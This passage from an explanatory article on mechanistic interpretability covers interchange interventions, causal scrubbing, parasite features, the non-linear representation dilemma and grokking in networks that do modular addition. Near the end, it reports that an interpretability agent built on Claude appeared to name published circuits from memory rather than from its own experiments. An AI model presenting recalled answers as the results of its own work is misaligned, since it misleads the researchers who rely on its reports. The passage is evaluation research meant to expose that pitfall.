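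The comparison with unrotated units is less conclusive because the researchers tried only blocks of neighbouring units, out of about 600 million ways to choose 16 units from 32. Their search missed better choices. The units nearest to the rotated axes scored 0.73, compared with 0.60 for those the search found.

A perfect score also does not show whether the network stores the relation itself or the two objects, from which a later layer could compute the relation. To check, the researchers searched for the first object's identity in the coordinates that held the first pair's relation. They again got about 0.50, so the network seems to have kept the relation and dropped the objects.

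A second experiment had a different result. The researchers trained BERT to judge pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found coordinates that seemed to represent whether the first word implies the second, with an accuracy of 1.00. But inside those coordinates they could find the identity of a single word with an accuracy of up to 0.98, so the coordinates stored the two words rather than the relation between them.

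The carry test needs the same check. Four units that hold the digits 7 and 5 could pass it if a later layer uses them only to work out the carry. Replacing both digits with the source's 1 and 4 would change the answer from 62 to 52. Unlike a single carry, the two digits could also be replaced separately. Replacing only the 5 with the 4 would leave the answer at 62, because 7 + 4 still carries, and replacing only the 7 with the 1 would give 52.

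### Causal scrubbing

A researcher can also predict that changing the network's internal states will leave its answer the same, rather than produce a specific wrong answer. Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced this approach in 2022 as causal scrubbing. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as testing a hypothesis by resampling states in ways that should preserve the network's behaviour.

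If the four units hold only the carry, copying their state from 18 + 46 into 27 + 35 should leave the answer at 62, because both sums carry a 1. Idle units would pass this test too, so the researcher also tests every part that should be irrelevant under the hypothesis, replacing its state with one from a random sum. If the carry is actually in one of those parts, many answers will be wrong.

A vague hypothesis passes easily. If the hypothesis is that the whole state of the network matters, there is nothing to replace, so the network will behave as before. The result is therefore informative only if the hypothesis implies that much of the network is irrelevant. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats causal scrubbing and activation patching as parts of one theory.

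### Too narrow a set of inputs

The pair 27 + 35 and 21 + 34 illustrates the procedure, but it cannot show whether the four units hold the carry or the tens digit of the answer, with the carry already added. Both sums have the tens digits 2 and 3, so the two cases give the same result. Replacing the base's carry with the source's absence of a carry gives 52, and so does replacing the base's tens digit with the source's 5.

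If the tens digits in both sums of every pair added up to the same number, units that hold the front part of the answer would score 100% on a test for the carry. With random sources they would score only 6.7%, because the tens digits of two random sums seldom add up to the same number. Mueller and colleagues give an example in which the units' values during 17 + 25 are replaced with their values from 30 + 47, which has a carry of 0. The output changes from 42 to 32 if the units hold the carry, or to 72 if they hold the tens digit of the answer.

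Mueller and colleagues suspect that this kind of confusion affected one of their own results. A place in the network appeared to hold the carry because the carry was perfectly correlated with the tens digit of the answer in the pairs they used, but it probably held the tens digit. A search that adjusts a rotation until the score is high will exploit any such correlation, so researchers should test the rotation on pairs that differ in kind from the ones they used to find it.

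### Backup components

A network may store the carry in two places and add 1 to the tens if either contains a 1. Replacing one copy with a 0 while the network computes 27 + 35 then has no effect, because the other copy still contains a 1, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the copy that was changed.

The reverse swap reveals the copy. With 21 + 34 as the base and 27 + 35 as the source, the swap puts a 1 in one copy, and the answer rises from 55 to 65. Each copy therefore passes on half of the pairs with different carries, and scores about 75% on random pairs. Replacing both copies together raises the score to 100%. Scoring the two directions separately and replacing combinations of places can reveal a backup that a single average hides, but a large network has too many combinations to try them all.

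### States that never occur naturally

Interchange interventions have an advantage over setting units to zero or adding noise because, as Mueller and colleagues note, they give each part only values that it takes on some input. The combination of values can still be one that the network would never reach by itself. For example, units digits of 7 and 5 always produce a carry of 1, so a test that sets the carry to 0 creates such a state.

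The test is partly meant to create combinations of states that never arise on real sums, because an algorithm's rules cover those combinations too, as do the rules of Chalmers's combinatorial-state automata. But the rest of the network may respond to such a combination through connections that have no effect on real sums. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is about this problem.

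A rotation can make a network appear to use a carry when it doesn't. For example, a network could look up every sum in a full table and also have two spare units that affect none of the 10,000 answers. The first is 2 when the units digits add up to 10 or more and 0 otherwise, but it has no outgoing connections. The second is always 0, but setting it to another value would make the network add that value to the tens.

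Turning the axes by 45 degrees puts one new axis midway between the two units. During the base sum, 27 + 35, the spare units are at (2, 0), and during the source sum, 21 + 34, they are at (0, 0). Replacing the base's coordinate along the new axis with the source's moves the base to (1, −1). The second unit now subtracts 1 from the tens, and the answer is 52. The reverse swap adds 1 to the tens. This network would score 100% across all pairs, although it looks up whole answers and never carries.

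*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related failure. A parasite feature combines a direction that distinguishes inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. In this version, the network does normally use the steering direction. In the paper's hypothetical example, a language model has an extra unit that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but connects to nothing else. A suitable map can link this unit to the direction that controls whether the model writes "is" or "are", so that gender seems to determine the verb.

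Sutter and colleagues also found parasite features in real language models, including one for the carry in two-digit addition. Distributed alignment search found them using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. High interchange intervention accuracy is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that the network carries when it adds.

Researchers can catch some of these cases by replacing each unit in the successful direction separately. In the table with two spare units, replacing the first unit alone changes nothing, because no later part of the network uses it. Replacing the second alone also changes nothing, because it is 0 on every sum. Researchers can also compare the activations after each swap with those from ordinary sums. In this table, a successful swap sets the second unit to −1 or 1, values it never takes on any of the 10,000 problems.

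## How far a match between an algorithm and a network can be trusted

A network that looks up every sum can get a perfect score on the carry test if it has two suitable spare units and the researcher may rotate the axes. With more flexible alignment maps, it doesn't need the spare units. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it if the map is unrestricted and some mild assumptions hold. Putnam made a similar claim about rocks, but this result is harder to dismiss because the match also holds under interventions.

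### How the proof builds a map

Distributed alignment search uses a rotation to convert a layer's activations into new coordinates and back. In the theorem, the alignment map can be any rule that pairs each set of activations with exactly one set of coordinates.

Suppose a network looks up whole sums, and the hypothesis is that it carries. For this case, the construction in the proof goes roughly as follows:

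1. List the states that the layer takes on the 10,000 sums. Give each state new coordinates, any one of which is enough to identify the sum. Every coordinate for 27 + 35 could be the number 2,735, for example.
2. Let the first coordinate stand for the carry. Anyone can read the carry off it, because 2,735 reveals the units digits 7 and 5.
3. Perform an interchange intervention with 21 + 34 as the source. The first coordinate becomes 2,134 and the others stay at 2,735. No sum produces this combination, so the map can convert it into any state not already in use.
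4. Work out what the carrying algorithm gives for 27 + 35 with the carry from 21 + 34, which is 52. Convert the combination into a state from which the network outputs 52.

If the map does this for every pair of sums, the network gets a perfect score. But the map then needs entries for 99,990,000 pairs, and someone has to run the carrying algorithm to fill them in. The network only turns the chosen state into an answer. For algorithms with several variables, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer.

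The theorem has five assumptions:

| Assumption | What it means for a network that adds |
|---|---|
| Countable inputs | One could list the possible problems one by one |
| No lost inputs | In every layer, each problem produces a different state |
| Reachable outputs | In every layer, some state leads to each possible answer |
| Enough room | The algorithm's variables fit into the layers in the right order, with a unit to spare in each |
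| Success at the task | The network gives the right answers |

A network can satisfy the second assumption even if it seems to discard the digits of 47 + 38 and keep only the answer, 85, because a trace of the digits in a distant decimal place is enough. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost surely satisfy it before training if their activations have unlimited precision. They also checked 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network and found no two with the same state. The third assumption can fail in language models because some have words in their vocabulary that they can never output, though such words seem to be rare.

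### Perfect matches with untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that a search would find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore searched for three kinds of map. The simplest used the network's own units, the second used rotations, and the third used a RevNet, a neural network whose steps can all be reversed.

They began with the task of judging whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. When they used rotations to map between the algorithm and the network, the match for the relations was good in the first layers but much worse in the third, which seemed to show where the network held the relations in an accessible form. When they used a RevNet instead, the match was almost perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence about location. In an untrained network with random connection strengths, the most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy, where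 guessing would give about 50%.

The researchers also tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and it outputs the other person's name. RevNet maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of all four sizes, although only the two larger models learned the task in training.

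The theorem assumes that the model can do the task, so it doesn't cover untrained models, which can't. The skill must have come from the map, which the search adjusted over a million interventions until it could make a random network output the right name.

Some searches failed. No type of map did better than about 50% for the algorithm that keeps the identity of the first object. The RevNet stayed below 55% even on the 1.28 million examples used to fit it, but passed 99% when fitted to only 1,000, so it seems to have lacked the capacity for the full set. The researchers also reran their search on five versions of the largest Pythia model and found no good map for one that had learned the task, perhaps because of poor search settings. The match with an untrained model failed when the test used names absent from the search.

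Most of the searches for these maps succeeded. In their 2025 account of implementation, Geiger and colleagues describe the maps as very hard to find and write that even RevNets could not learn them, but that is true only of the searches that failed. An ordinary search can produce a false match, so the theorem matters in practice.

### A good explanation predicts new behaviour

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map can match the two, because a researcher can use the map, however strange, to control the network as the algorithm describes, changing one variable while leaving the others alone. They add that it can be true that a network implements an algorithm without this explaining much.

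They illustrate this with two circuits for the same-or-different task. The obvious circuit compares each pair and checks whether the results agree. The other has one part that compares the first pair and another that works out the final answer directly from all four objects, but no part that compares the second pair. The second pair matches exactly when the first comparison and the final answer are both "yes" or both "no", so a map can recover the missing comparison and turn this circuit into the obvious one. To set the missing comparison to "yes", a researcher would have to rewire the part that works out the answer so that it copies the first comparison.

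The full table can acquire a carry in the same way. Suppose we add a part that sums the tens digits but that the table never uses. For 27 + 35, this part holds 5 and the table gives 6 as the front part of the answer, so a map can define the carry as 6 − 5 = 1. Setting this carry to 0 means replacing the table's 6 with the 5. The answer becomes 52, which is also what the carrying algorithm gives when its carry is set to 0. The same procedure works for all 10,000 sums.

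On the liberal view, this machine implements column addition. Someone who relied on that description might expect it to add 127 + 135 by repeating the tens step, but it has no entry for that sum. "It looks up whole sums" explains the machine better, because it predicts both its successes up to 99 + 99 and its failures on larger numbers.

Geiger and colleagues judge explanations by this standard and extend it to predicting what a system will do after further training. For example, if a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows after learning to tell up from down.

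They cite Huang and colleagues (2025) as evidence that internal variables can support such predictions. Huang and colleagues located variables in language models using only linear maps, which include rotations. They then used these variables to predict behaviour on altered versions of a task, including some on which other prediction methods could fail. For example, a model that judges whether a price lies between two limits might receive the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Roughly, a model succeeds when it fits the new input into the algorithm it already uses.

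How much such a test shows depends on how new the inputs are. In the experiment with untrained Pythia models, the false match held on new sentences with familiar names but failed on new names. The trained model's match held even on new names, with a perfect score for the RevNet and a fairly high one for rotations. For the carry, testing new pairings of the sums used to find the map would therefore not be enough. A researcher could instead find the map using only numbers below 50 and then test it on larger ones.

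### Limiting the map

A more direct remedy is to limit the map so that it can't compute the algorithm itself. For example, a rotation of a few dozen units has far too few adjustable numbers to store answers for 100 million pairs of sums. The researcher should choose the type of map before seeing any scores, because trying more and more flexible maps will eventually produce a good match with almost any network.

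But a strict limit can hide a variable that the network uses. Researchers who allow only rotations may miss a carry that the network stores in a more complicated form, but if they allow any transformation, they will find a carry even where the network doesn't use one. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Some networks do store information in more complicated forms. Geiger and colleagues describe how Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat series of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as a size, so symbols at different positions shared the same line.

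Geiger and colleagues know of no case where a large pretrained language model stores a variable non-linearly and uses it to produce its behaviour. Rotations are therefore a reasonable first choice for such models, but the only reason no counterexample is known may be that researchers have seldom tried other maps.

Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network helps show how much the map contributes. The largest Pythia model in the study began to learn the naming task after about 3,000 training steps. When the map was a large RevNet, the match with the algorithm was almost perfect at every stage, including before training. Accuracy with rotations rose roughly in line with the model's own, which is a reason to trust them more. However, it was sometimes higher than the model's, so rotations may also have supplied part of the skill.

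If the carry test gives 95% on a trained network and 93% on an untrained copy, the 95% is weak evidence about what training produced. A low score on the untrained copy would make it stronger evidence, but the trained network could still be a lookup table with extra components that happen to pass the test.

### Comparing rival algorithms

A high score is also weak evidence if another algorithm would score just as well. Sutter and colleagues tested this with a task that has two equivalent solutions. The network receives three pairs of objects and must answer "yes" if the second pair matches and at least one of the others does. One algorithm checks whether the first and second pairs both match, then whether the second and third both match, and answers "yes" if either check succeeds. The other checks whether the second pair matches, then whether the first or third does, and answers "yes" only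 if both checks succeed. The two algorithms always give the same answer, but neither one's intermediate results are enough to work out the other's.

The researchers trained networks to hold the intermediate results of one algorithm in their second layer, so they knew which algorithm each network should match. These are the approximate accuracies in that layer:

| Network trained to use | Map | Score for first algorithm | Score for second algorithm |
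|---|---|---|---|
| First algorithm | Rotation | 100% | 75% |
| First algorithm | RevNet | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Second algorithm | Rotation | 65% | 100% |
| Second algorithm | RevNet | 100% | 100% |

Tests with rotations identified the right algorithm in both cases, while tests with the RevNet could not distinguish it from the wrong one. A researcher who tested only the wrong algorithm with a RevNet would have seen an excellent score and no sign that the algorithm was wrong.

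According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that more than one algorithm can match a single network, and that one algorithm can match different parts of it. Finding one circuit, a set of components that together perform a task, therefore does not rule out others.

A network can match two algorithms without the matches conflicting. For example, a network that compares both pairs in the same-or-different task also matches the simpler algorithm that specifies only the first comparison, because the simpler algorithm just leaves out a detail. The two algorithms for three pairs do conflict, since each requires intermediate results that the other does not provide. Before choosing between two matches, researchers should work out which intervention would give different results under each algorithm.

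### Equal accuracy, different circuits

Networks with the same behaviour can give different results even when the method of intervention is fixed. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 recurrent networks to read a series of 0s and 1s and track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. Like the carry, this variable has only two values. All 30 networks reached 100% accuracy.

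The researchers then ran interchange interventions on every set of hidden units, using another series as the source. They defined the circuit size as the number of units in the smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time. The circuit size was two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen networks and four units in one network.

They found similar differences in language models on the task of naming the recipient. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, needed three attention heads (components that gather information from earlier tokens). Five models with the same design, trained from different random starting points, needed only two each. All six were at least 98.9% accurate.

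These results show that accuracy does not determine how many components carry a variable. The networks may still use the same algorithm, since one could store the same odd-or-even variable in two units and another in three. The number of components also depends on the threshold. When He and colleagues raised it to 95%, some of the five retrained models needed three heads and others still needed two.

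### How many interventions a claim needs

Researchers usually estimate a success rate from a sample of interventions, so a set of units that seems to pass a threshold may have done so by luck. He and colleagues calculated how many interventions it takes to rule this out. The average number needed is at least

ln(1/α) / *D*\*,

where α is the accepted risk of certifying a false claim. *D*\* measures how much information one intervention gives, on average, for distinguishing the actual network from the most similar one for which the claim is false.

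If *D*\* is zero, no amount of data can tell the two systems apart. This happens when they give the same outputs and the researcher can observe only outputs. For one such pair, recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

For claims about circuits, *D*\* shrinks with the square of the gap between the best set's success rate and the threshold. Halving the gap therefore makes the claim about four times as expensive to certify. With one candidate set, a threshold of 90% and an accepted risk of 5%, the formula gives these minimum numbers:

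| True success rate | Gap above the threshold | Interventions needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 points | 180 |
| 92% | 2 points | 1,260 |
| 91% | 1 point | 5,230 |

When He and colleagues tested the method on recurrent networks and GPT-2 models, it took 3.5 to 19 times the minimum effort, but it is still practical. In seven newer language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, they certified 220 of 223 claims, and the effort required for 89% of the audits fell within the range they had registered in advance.

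A certificate of this kind removes doubt about sampling, but it applies only to the kinds of input and intervention in the experiment. If the units hold the tens digit of the answer and no test pair distinguishes it from the carry, more pairs of the same kind will only make the researcher more confident in the wrong conclusion that the units hold the carry.

### When an agent already knows the circuit

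Researchers have begun to hand this work to language models, which brings back the problem of memorisation. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The agent was given the components of a circuit, proposed what each one did, designed experiments, and revised its hypotheses. The researchers tested it on six circuits that people had already analysed, and a second model judged whether its explanations matched the published ones.

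The agent seemed competitive with human experts, but Claude showed signs of having memorised the published findings for at least one task and could guess others from superficial clues. An agent can therefore name the right circuit even if its experiments contributed nothing. The agent also did no better overall than the same model given a fixed set of experimental results and asked to answer in one step.

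The published answer is also not always a reliable standard. Earlier work had labelled one attention head in a Pythia model a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 other texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Grading against the published label would give a point to an agent that repeated it and might deny that point to one that reported its own measurements.

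As an alternative, they propose checking whether components that the agent describes as doing the same job can replace one another in the network. This check doesn't require a published answer. Another option would be to give the agent a network retrained from a new random start. GPT-2 small and its five retrained counterparts had circuits of different sizes, so an agent that recited the published circuit would probably be wrong about the new network. It would have to find the difference through its own experiments.

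## Small networks that pass from storing to computing

Tests on inputs and internal states are easiest to judge on a network whose procedure researchers already know in detail. The best-studied case is modular addition, in which sums wrap round at a fixed number, as in Liu and Lu's experiment. Modulo 113, 47 + 38 is still 85, but 97 + 38 is 22, because 135 is 22 more than 113. Small networks learning this task often get only their training examples right at first, and much later start to get nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

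### The discovery

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported the effect in small transformers trained to fill in tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97. Each number was a separate symbol without digits, so a network could learn about 47 only from equations that contained it. The researchers trained the networks on a random share of the equations and tested them on the rest.

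The best-known graph in "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" shows a network learning division modulo 97, with half of the equations in the training data. The network was nearly perfect on these in under 1,000 training steps. On the other equations it made hardly any progress until about step 100,000, and it came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Someone who tested it at step 10,000 would have concluded that it had only memorised the training equations.

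Training and validation accuracy rose almost together when the training data covered a large share of the table, but the delay between them grew quickly as that share shrank. In a task about rearranging five objects, when the training data covered 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would multiply the median time by five to eight. For a few operations, such as *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the networks never generalised in the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

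Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, later induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on tables like these. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it even in linear regression. A late jump therefore doesn't show which algorithm a network has learned, and finding that out requires looking inside the network.

### Adding by turning

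*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. The model was trained on 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs, or about 3,830 sums. It soon got all of these right, and after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) it got nearly all the others right too.

The network's procedure places the numbers on a circle:

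1. It turns each number *a* into an angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. Each unit therefore adds *k*/113 of a full turn. The whole number *k* is the frequency, and the network holds the angle as a cosine and a sine.
2. It combines the two inputs using the identities  
cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)  
sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. It gives every candidate answer *c* from 0 to 112 the score  
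cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*),  
which is highest when *c* is the right answer.
4. It does this at several frequencies and adds up the scores.

For the sum 47 + 38 at frequency 14, one of the five this network used, each unit adds about 44.6 degrees. Leaving out full turns, 47 is at 296.3 degrees, with a cosine of 0.443 and a sine of −0.897, and 38 is at 254.9 degrees, with a cosine of −0.261 and a sine of −0.965. The angle-addition identities give a cosine of −0.981 and a sine of −0.193 for the sum. These are the cosine and sine of 191.2 degrees, which is the position of 85 on this circle.

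One frequency is enough to put 85 first, but only just. The other frequencies were 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the scores are:

| Candidate answer | Score at frequency 14 | Total over five frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 86 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 93 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 101 | 0.994 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer has a total above 2.59. Numbers that come close to 85 on one circle are usually far from it on another.

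The wrapping needs no extra step because, at frequency 14, 113 units make exactly 14 full turns, which puts 135 at the same angle as 22. The procedure also has no carrying step, because the network does not represent numbers as digits.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network. They replaced 433 of the 512 units in its middle layer with simple wave formulas, and the accuracy stayed the same. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network clearly worse. Removing any other frequency did no harm, and removing all the others at once improved the network. This evidence is much stronger than a match found with a very flexible alignment map, because a few waves cannot store the answers to 12,769 sums.

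### What the test score hides

Once they knew the procedure, the researchers could look for it at earlier stages of training. They used the loss, a measure of error that is high when a network gives the right answer a low probability, and calculated it after removing part of the output:

| Measure | What the researchers removed | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted loss | Everything except the waves at the five key frequencies (and a constant) | How well the network does with the general procedure alone |
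| Excluded loss | Only the waves at the key frequencies | How well it does on its training sums without the general procedure |

Excluded loss works because a stored list of answers has no reason to favour five frequencies. Removing those five should hardly affect stored answers, but it should ruin the general procedure. The two measures revealed three phases:

| Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen sums |
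|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 (memorisation) | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| 1,400–9,400 (circuit formation) | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| 9,400–14,000 (cleanup) | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

Throughout the middle phase, the network got its training sums right, but it came to rely less on stored answers and more on the waves. It had therefore learned most of the general procedure before its test score improved.

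The general algorithm had little effect on unseen sums at first because the stored answers interfered with it. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes them as noise that heavily hampers the algorithm. Suppose that on an unseen sum the general algorithm adds 6 to the right answer's score, while the stored solution adds 10 to a wrong answer's. If the 10 shrinks to 7, the output is still wrong, but once it falls below 6, the output becomes right. A gradual change inside the network can therefore produce a sudden jump in accuracy if the output becomes right for most sums at about the same time.

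Tests that only compare outputs do not detect the middle phase. Counterfactual memorisation, averaged over all pairs, is the accuracy on training sums minus the accuracy on unseen sums. This difference would still have been high at epoch 5,000, although the general procedure was already forming.

Researchers must know the final network's key frequencies before they can apply either measure to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come. The measures also work less well on other tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that in modular subtraction, keeping only the key frequencies made the loss much worse, because the network also depended on other frequencies.

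### Why the general procedure wins

A network that already gets every training sum right might seem to have no reason to change. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that weight decay provides one. Weight decay is a penalty on large parameters, so training reduces the total

loss on the training examples + α × ½ × (size of the parameters)²,

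where α sets the strength of the penalty. Even when every answer is right, training can lower the first term by raising the scores of the right answers. This usually requires larger parameters, which increases the second term. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores with small parameters, and training gradually shifts towards the more efficient circuit.

On this account, grokking happens only if a general circuit and a memorising circuit both fit the training data, and the general one is more efficient but develops more slowly. Varma and colleagues built a simple simulation that met these conditions, and its success on unseen examples jumped late. The delay disappeared when they made the two circuits develop equally fast, and the simulation never succeeded on unseen examples when they made the general circuit less efficient.

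The amount of data determines which circuit is more efficient. A partial table needs a new entry for every new sum, but a carrying machine can handle more sums without new parts. To simplify, suppose a stored solution uses 1 unit of resources for every 100 training sums, while the general procedure always uses 15. Storing then uses fewer resources below 1,500 sums and more above.

Varma and colleagues used addition modulo 113 to compare networks that store answers with networks that compute them. They trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only store. As the number of examples grew, these networks needed larger parameters to reach the same scores, while networks that had learned the general procedure did not.

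The theory also predicted that a network could go back to storing, which the researchers called ungrokking. They trained networks to perfect accuracy on all the sums, then continued training them on a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on test sums fell from almost perfect to almost zero. This threshold did not depend on the strength of weight decay, as the theory had also predicted.

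Every sum in the small subset was correct, so the general procedure still fit the new training data, but it was no longer the most efficient way to do so. Evidence that a network computes addition therefore applies to the network as it was when tested, and may no longer hold after further training, even if every example is correct.

Near the threshold, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, and at least six settled at middling test accuracy long after they had learned their training data. One got 83% of the test sums right and seems to have ended up with a mixture of both solutions.

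The main gap in the theory is that it doesn't fully explain why grokking can happen without weight decay. Power and colleagues didn't use weight decay in the run behind their famous graph, although they found that adding it greatly reduced the amount of data needed. But Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar penalty. Varma and colleagues admit that their explanation is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent, the usual training method, may itself favour efficient circuits. They also don't know why the general circuit develops more slowly.

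Efficiency also doesn't explain why the general circuit uses waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not find waves just because they can solve the task. It tries to derive them from statistics of the training data, in two-layer networks trained on sums with some randomly corrupted answers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also traces how two-layer networks reach their final procedure during training.

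### The clock and the pizza

Networks that add perfectly may not all combine the angles in the same way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply parts of the two inputs together. The other had constant attention, which could only add the inputs.

Zhong and colleagues gave the name "clock" to the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had found, because it adds angles as we add hours on a clock. The network with constant attention lacked the multiplication that this procedure requires. They concluded that this network used another procedure, which they called the "pizza" and which works with points inside the circle.

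On a clock face, for example, 12 + 1, 11 + 2 and 10 + 3 all come to 1. If we mark the midpoint between the two numbers in each pair, all three midpoints lie on one line through the centre, along which the hour hand points at half past twelve. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by determining which line the midpoint is nearest to. In symbols, the midpoint of *a* and *b* is

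cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)).

The part in brackets gives the direction, which depends only on the sum. The factor in front gives the distance from the centre, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is then the centre whatever their sum. On a clock face, 12 and 6 have the same midpoint as 1 and 7, although the sums differ. No two of 59 evenly spaced numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one may be close together on another. When the researchers kept only one of the circles, the network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, but with three it was 91.4%.

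The two procedures give different scores to a candidate answer *c*:

clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))  
pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

A pizza network should therefore be less confident about numbers far apart on its circles. The researchers measured this on a scale from 0 to 1, where a low value means confidence depends strongly on the distance. The value was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention. For each of the constant-attention network's three main circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

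Both networks got every sum right, so a tester who saw only their answers could not have told them apart. The difference showed in the scores behind the answers, much as differences between people can show in their response times.

Many networks fitted neither description. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged their numbers in clean circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail.

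### One algorithm or several?

Two papers from 2025 argue that these differences are smaller than they seem. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose that all these networks follow an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For instance, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

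Each frequency in the networks narrows down the candidates similarly but less sharply. In the sum above, frequency 14 gave 86 a clearly lower score than 85, but gave 93 and 101 almost the same score as 85. Adding the other frequencies put all three far below 85. McCracken and colleagues proved that, with waves of this kind, the number of frequencies needed for one answer to score clearly highest grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found about this many in trained networks.

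This unifies the networks at a fairly abstract level. McCracken and colleagues accept that clock and pizza networks may carry out the same plan with very different circuits. They also found that the later layers of deeper transformers contain waves of the sum *a* + *b* as well as separate waves of *a* and *b*. In simpler networks without attention, the separate waves were enough.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that a clock network and a pizza network trained by Zhong and colleagues use the same algorithm, and that the clock algorithm, though possible in theory, does not arise naturally in training. They downloaded both networks and examined together all the first-layer units that shared a frequency. In both networks, the activations formed the same filled disc, as the pizza procedure predicts,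 whereas a true clock would have given only the rim.

Their result covers the input to the first layer of units after attention. Two networks could share this disc and still process it differently afterwards, so the result does not by itself explain why the outputs that Zhong and colleagues measured were so different. Even on this analysis, networks that solve the same task do not all represent it the same way. The paper also describes a network that receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together, and its activations form a torus, the surface of a ring, which needs four dimensions where the disc needs two.

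Whether two networks use the same procedure depends on how detailed the description is, as with Chalmers's column-by-column adders. The networks may all match at the level of the remainder theorem, but two networks that compute the same function on all inputs can still respond differently to a change in their internal states. For example, if only one of them uses frequency 14, removing that frequency damages only that network.

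### Beyond complete tables

These networks are unusually easy to study because researchers can check all 12,769 sums modulo 113 and know the task's mathematics in advance. Even so, Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to find the procedure. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) trained networks to add two, three, four or five numbers, and the late jump known as grokking grew weaker with each additional number.

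The general procedure also works only within a fixed range of numbers. The network has no symbol for 114, and its circles have exactly 113 places. Unlike the carrying machine, it would need new symbols and more training to add larger numbers.

Grokking is harder to define for language models. During pretraining, when they learn to predict text, they see most passages only about once, and the tasks they have trained on are hard to separate from those they haven't. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for it in ten snapshots from the pretraining of OLMoE, a seven-billion-parameter model. They counted a passage as memorised once the model's loss on it fell and stayed low. They measured generalisation by scores on standard tests, after some further training to follow instructions. Test scores typically improved only after the loss on related passages had levelled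 off, and the timing differed between groups of data.

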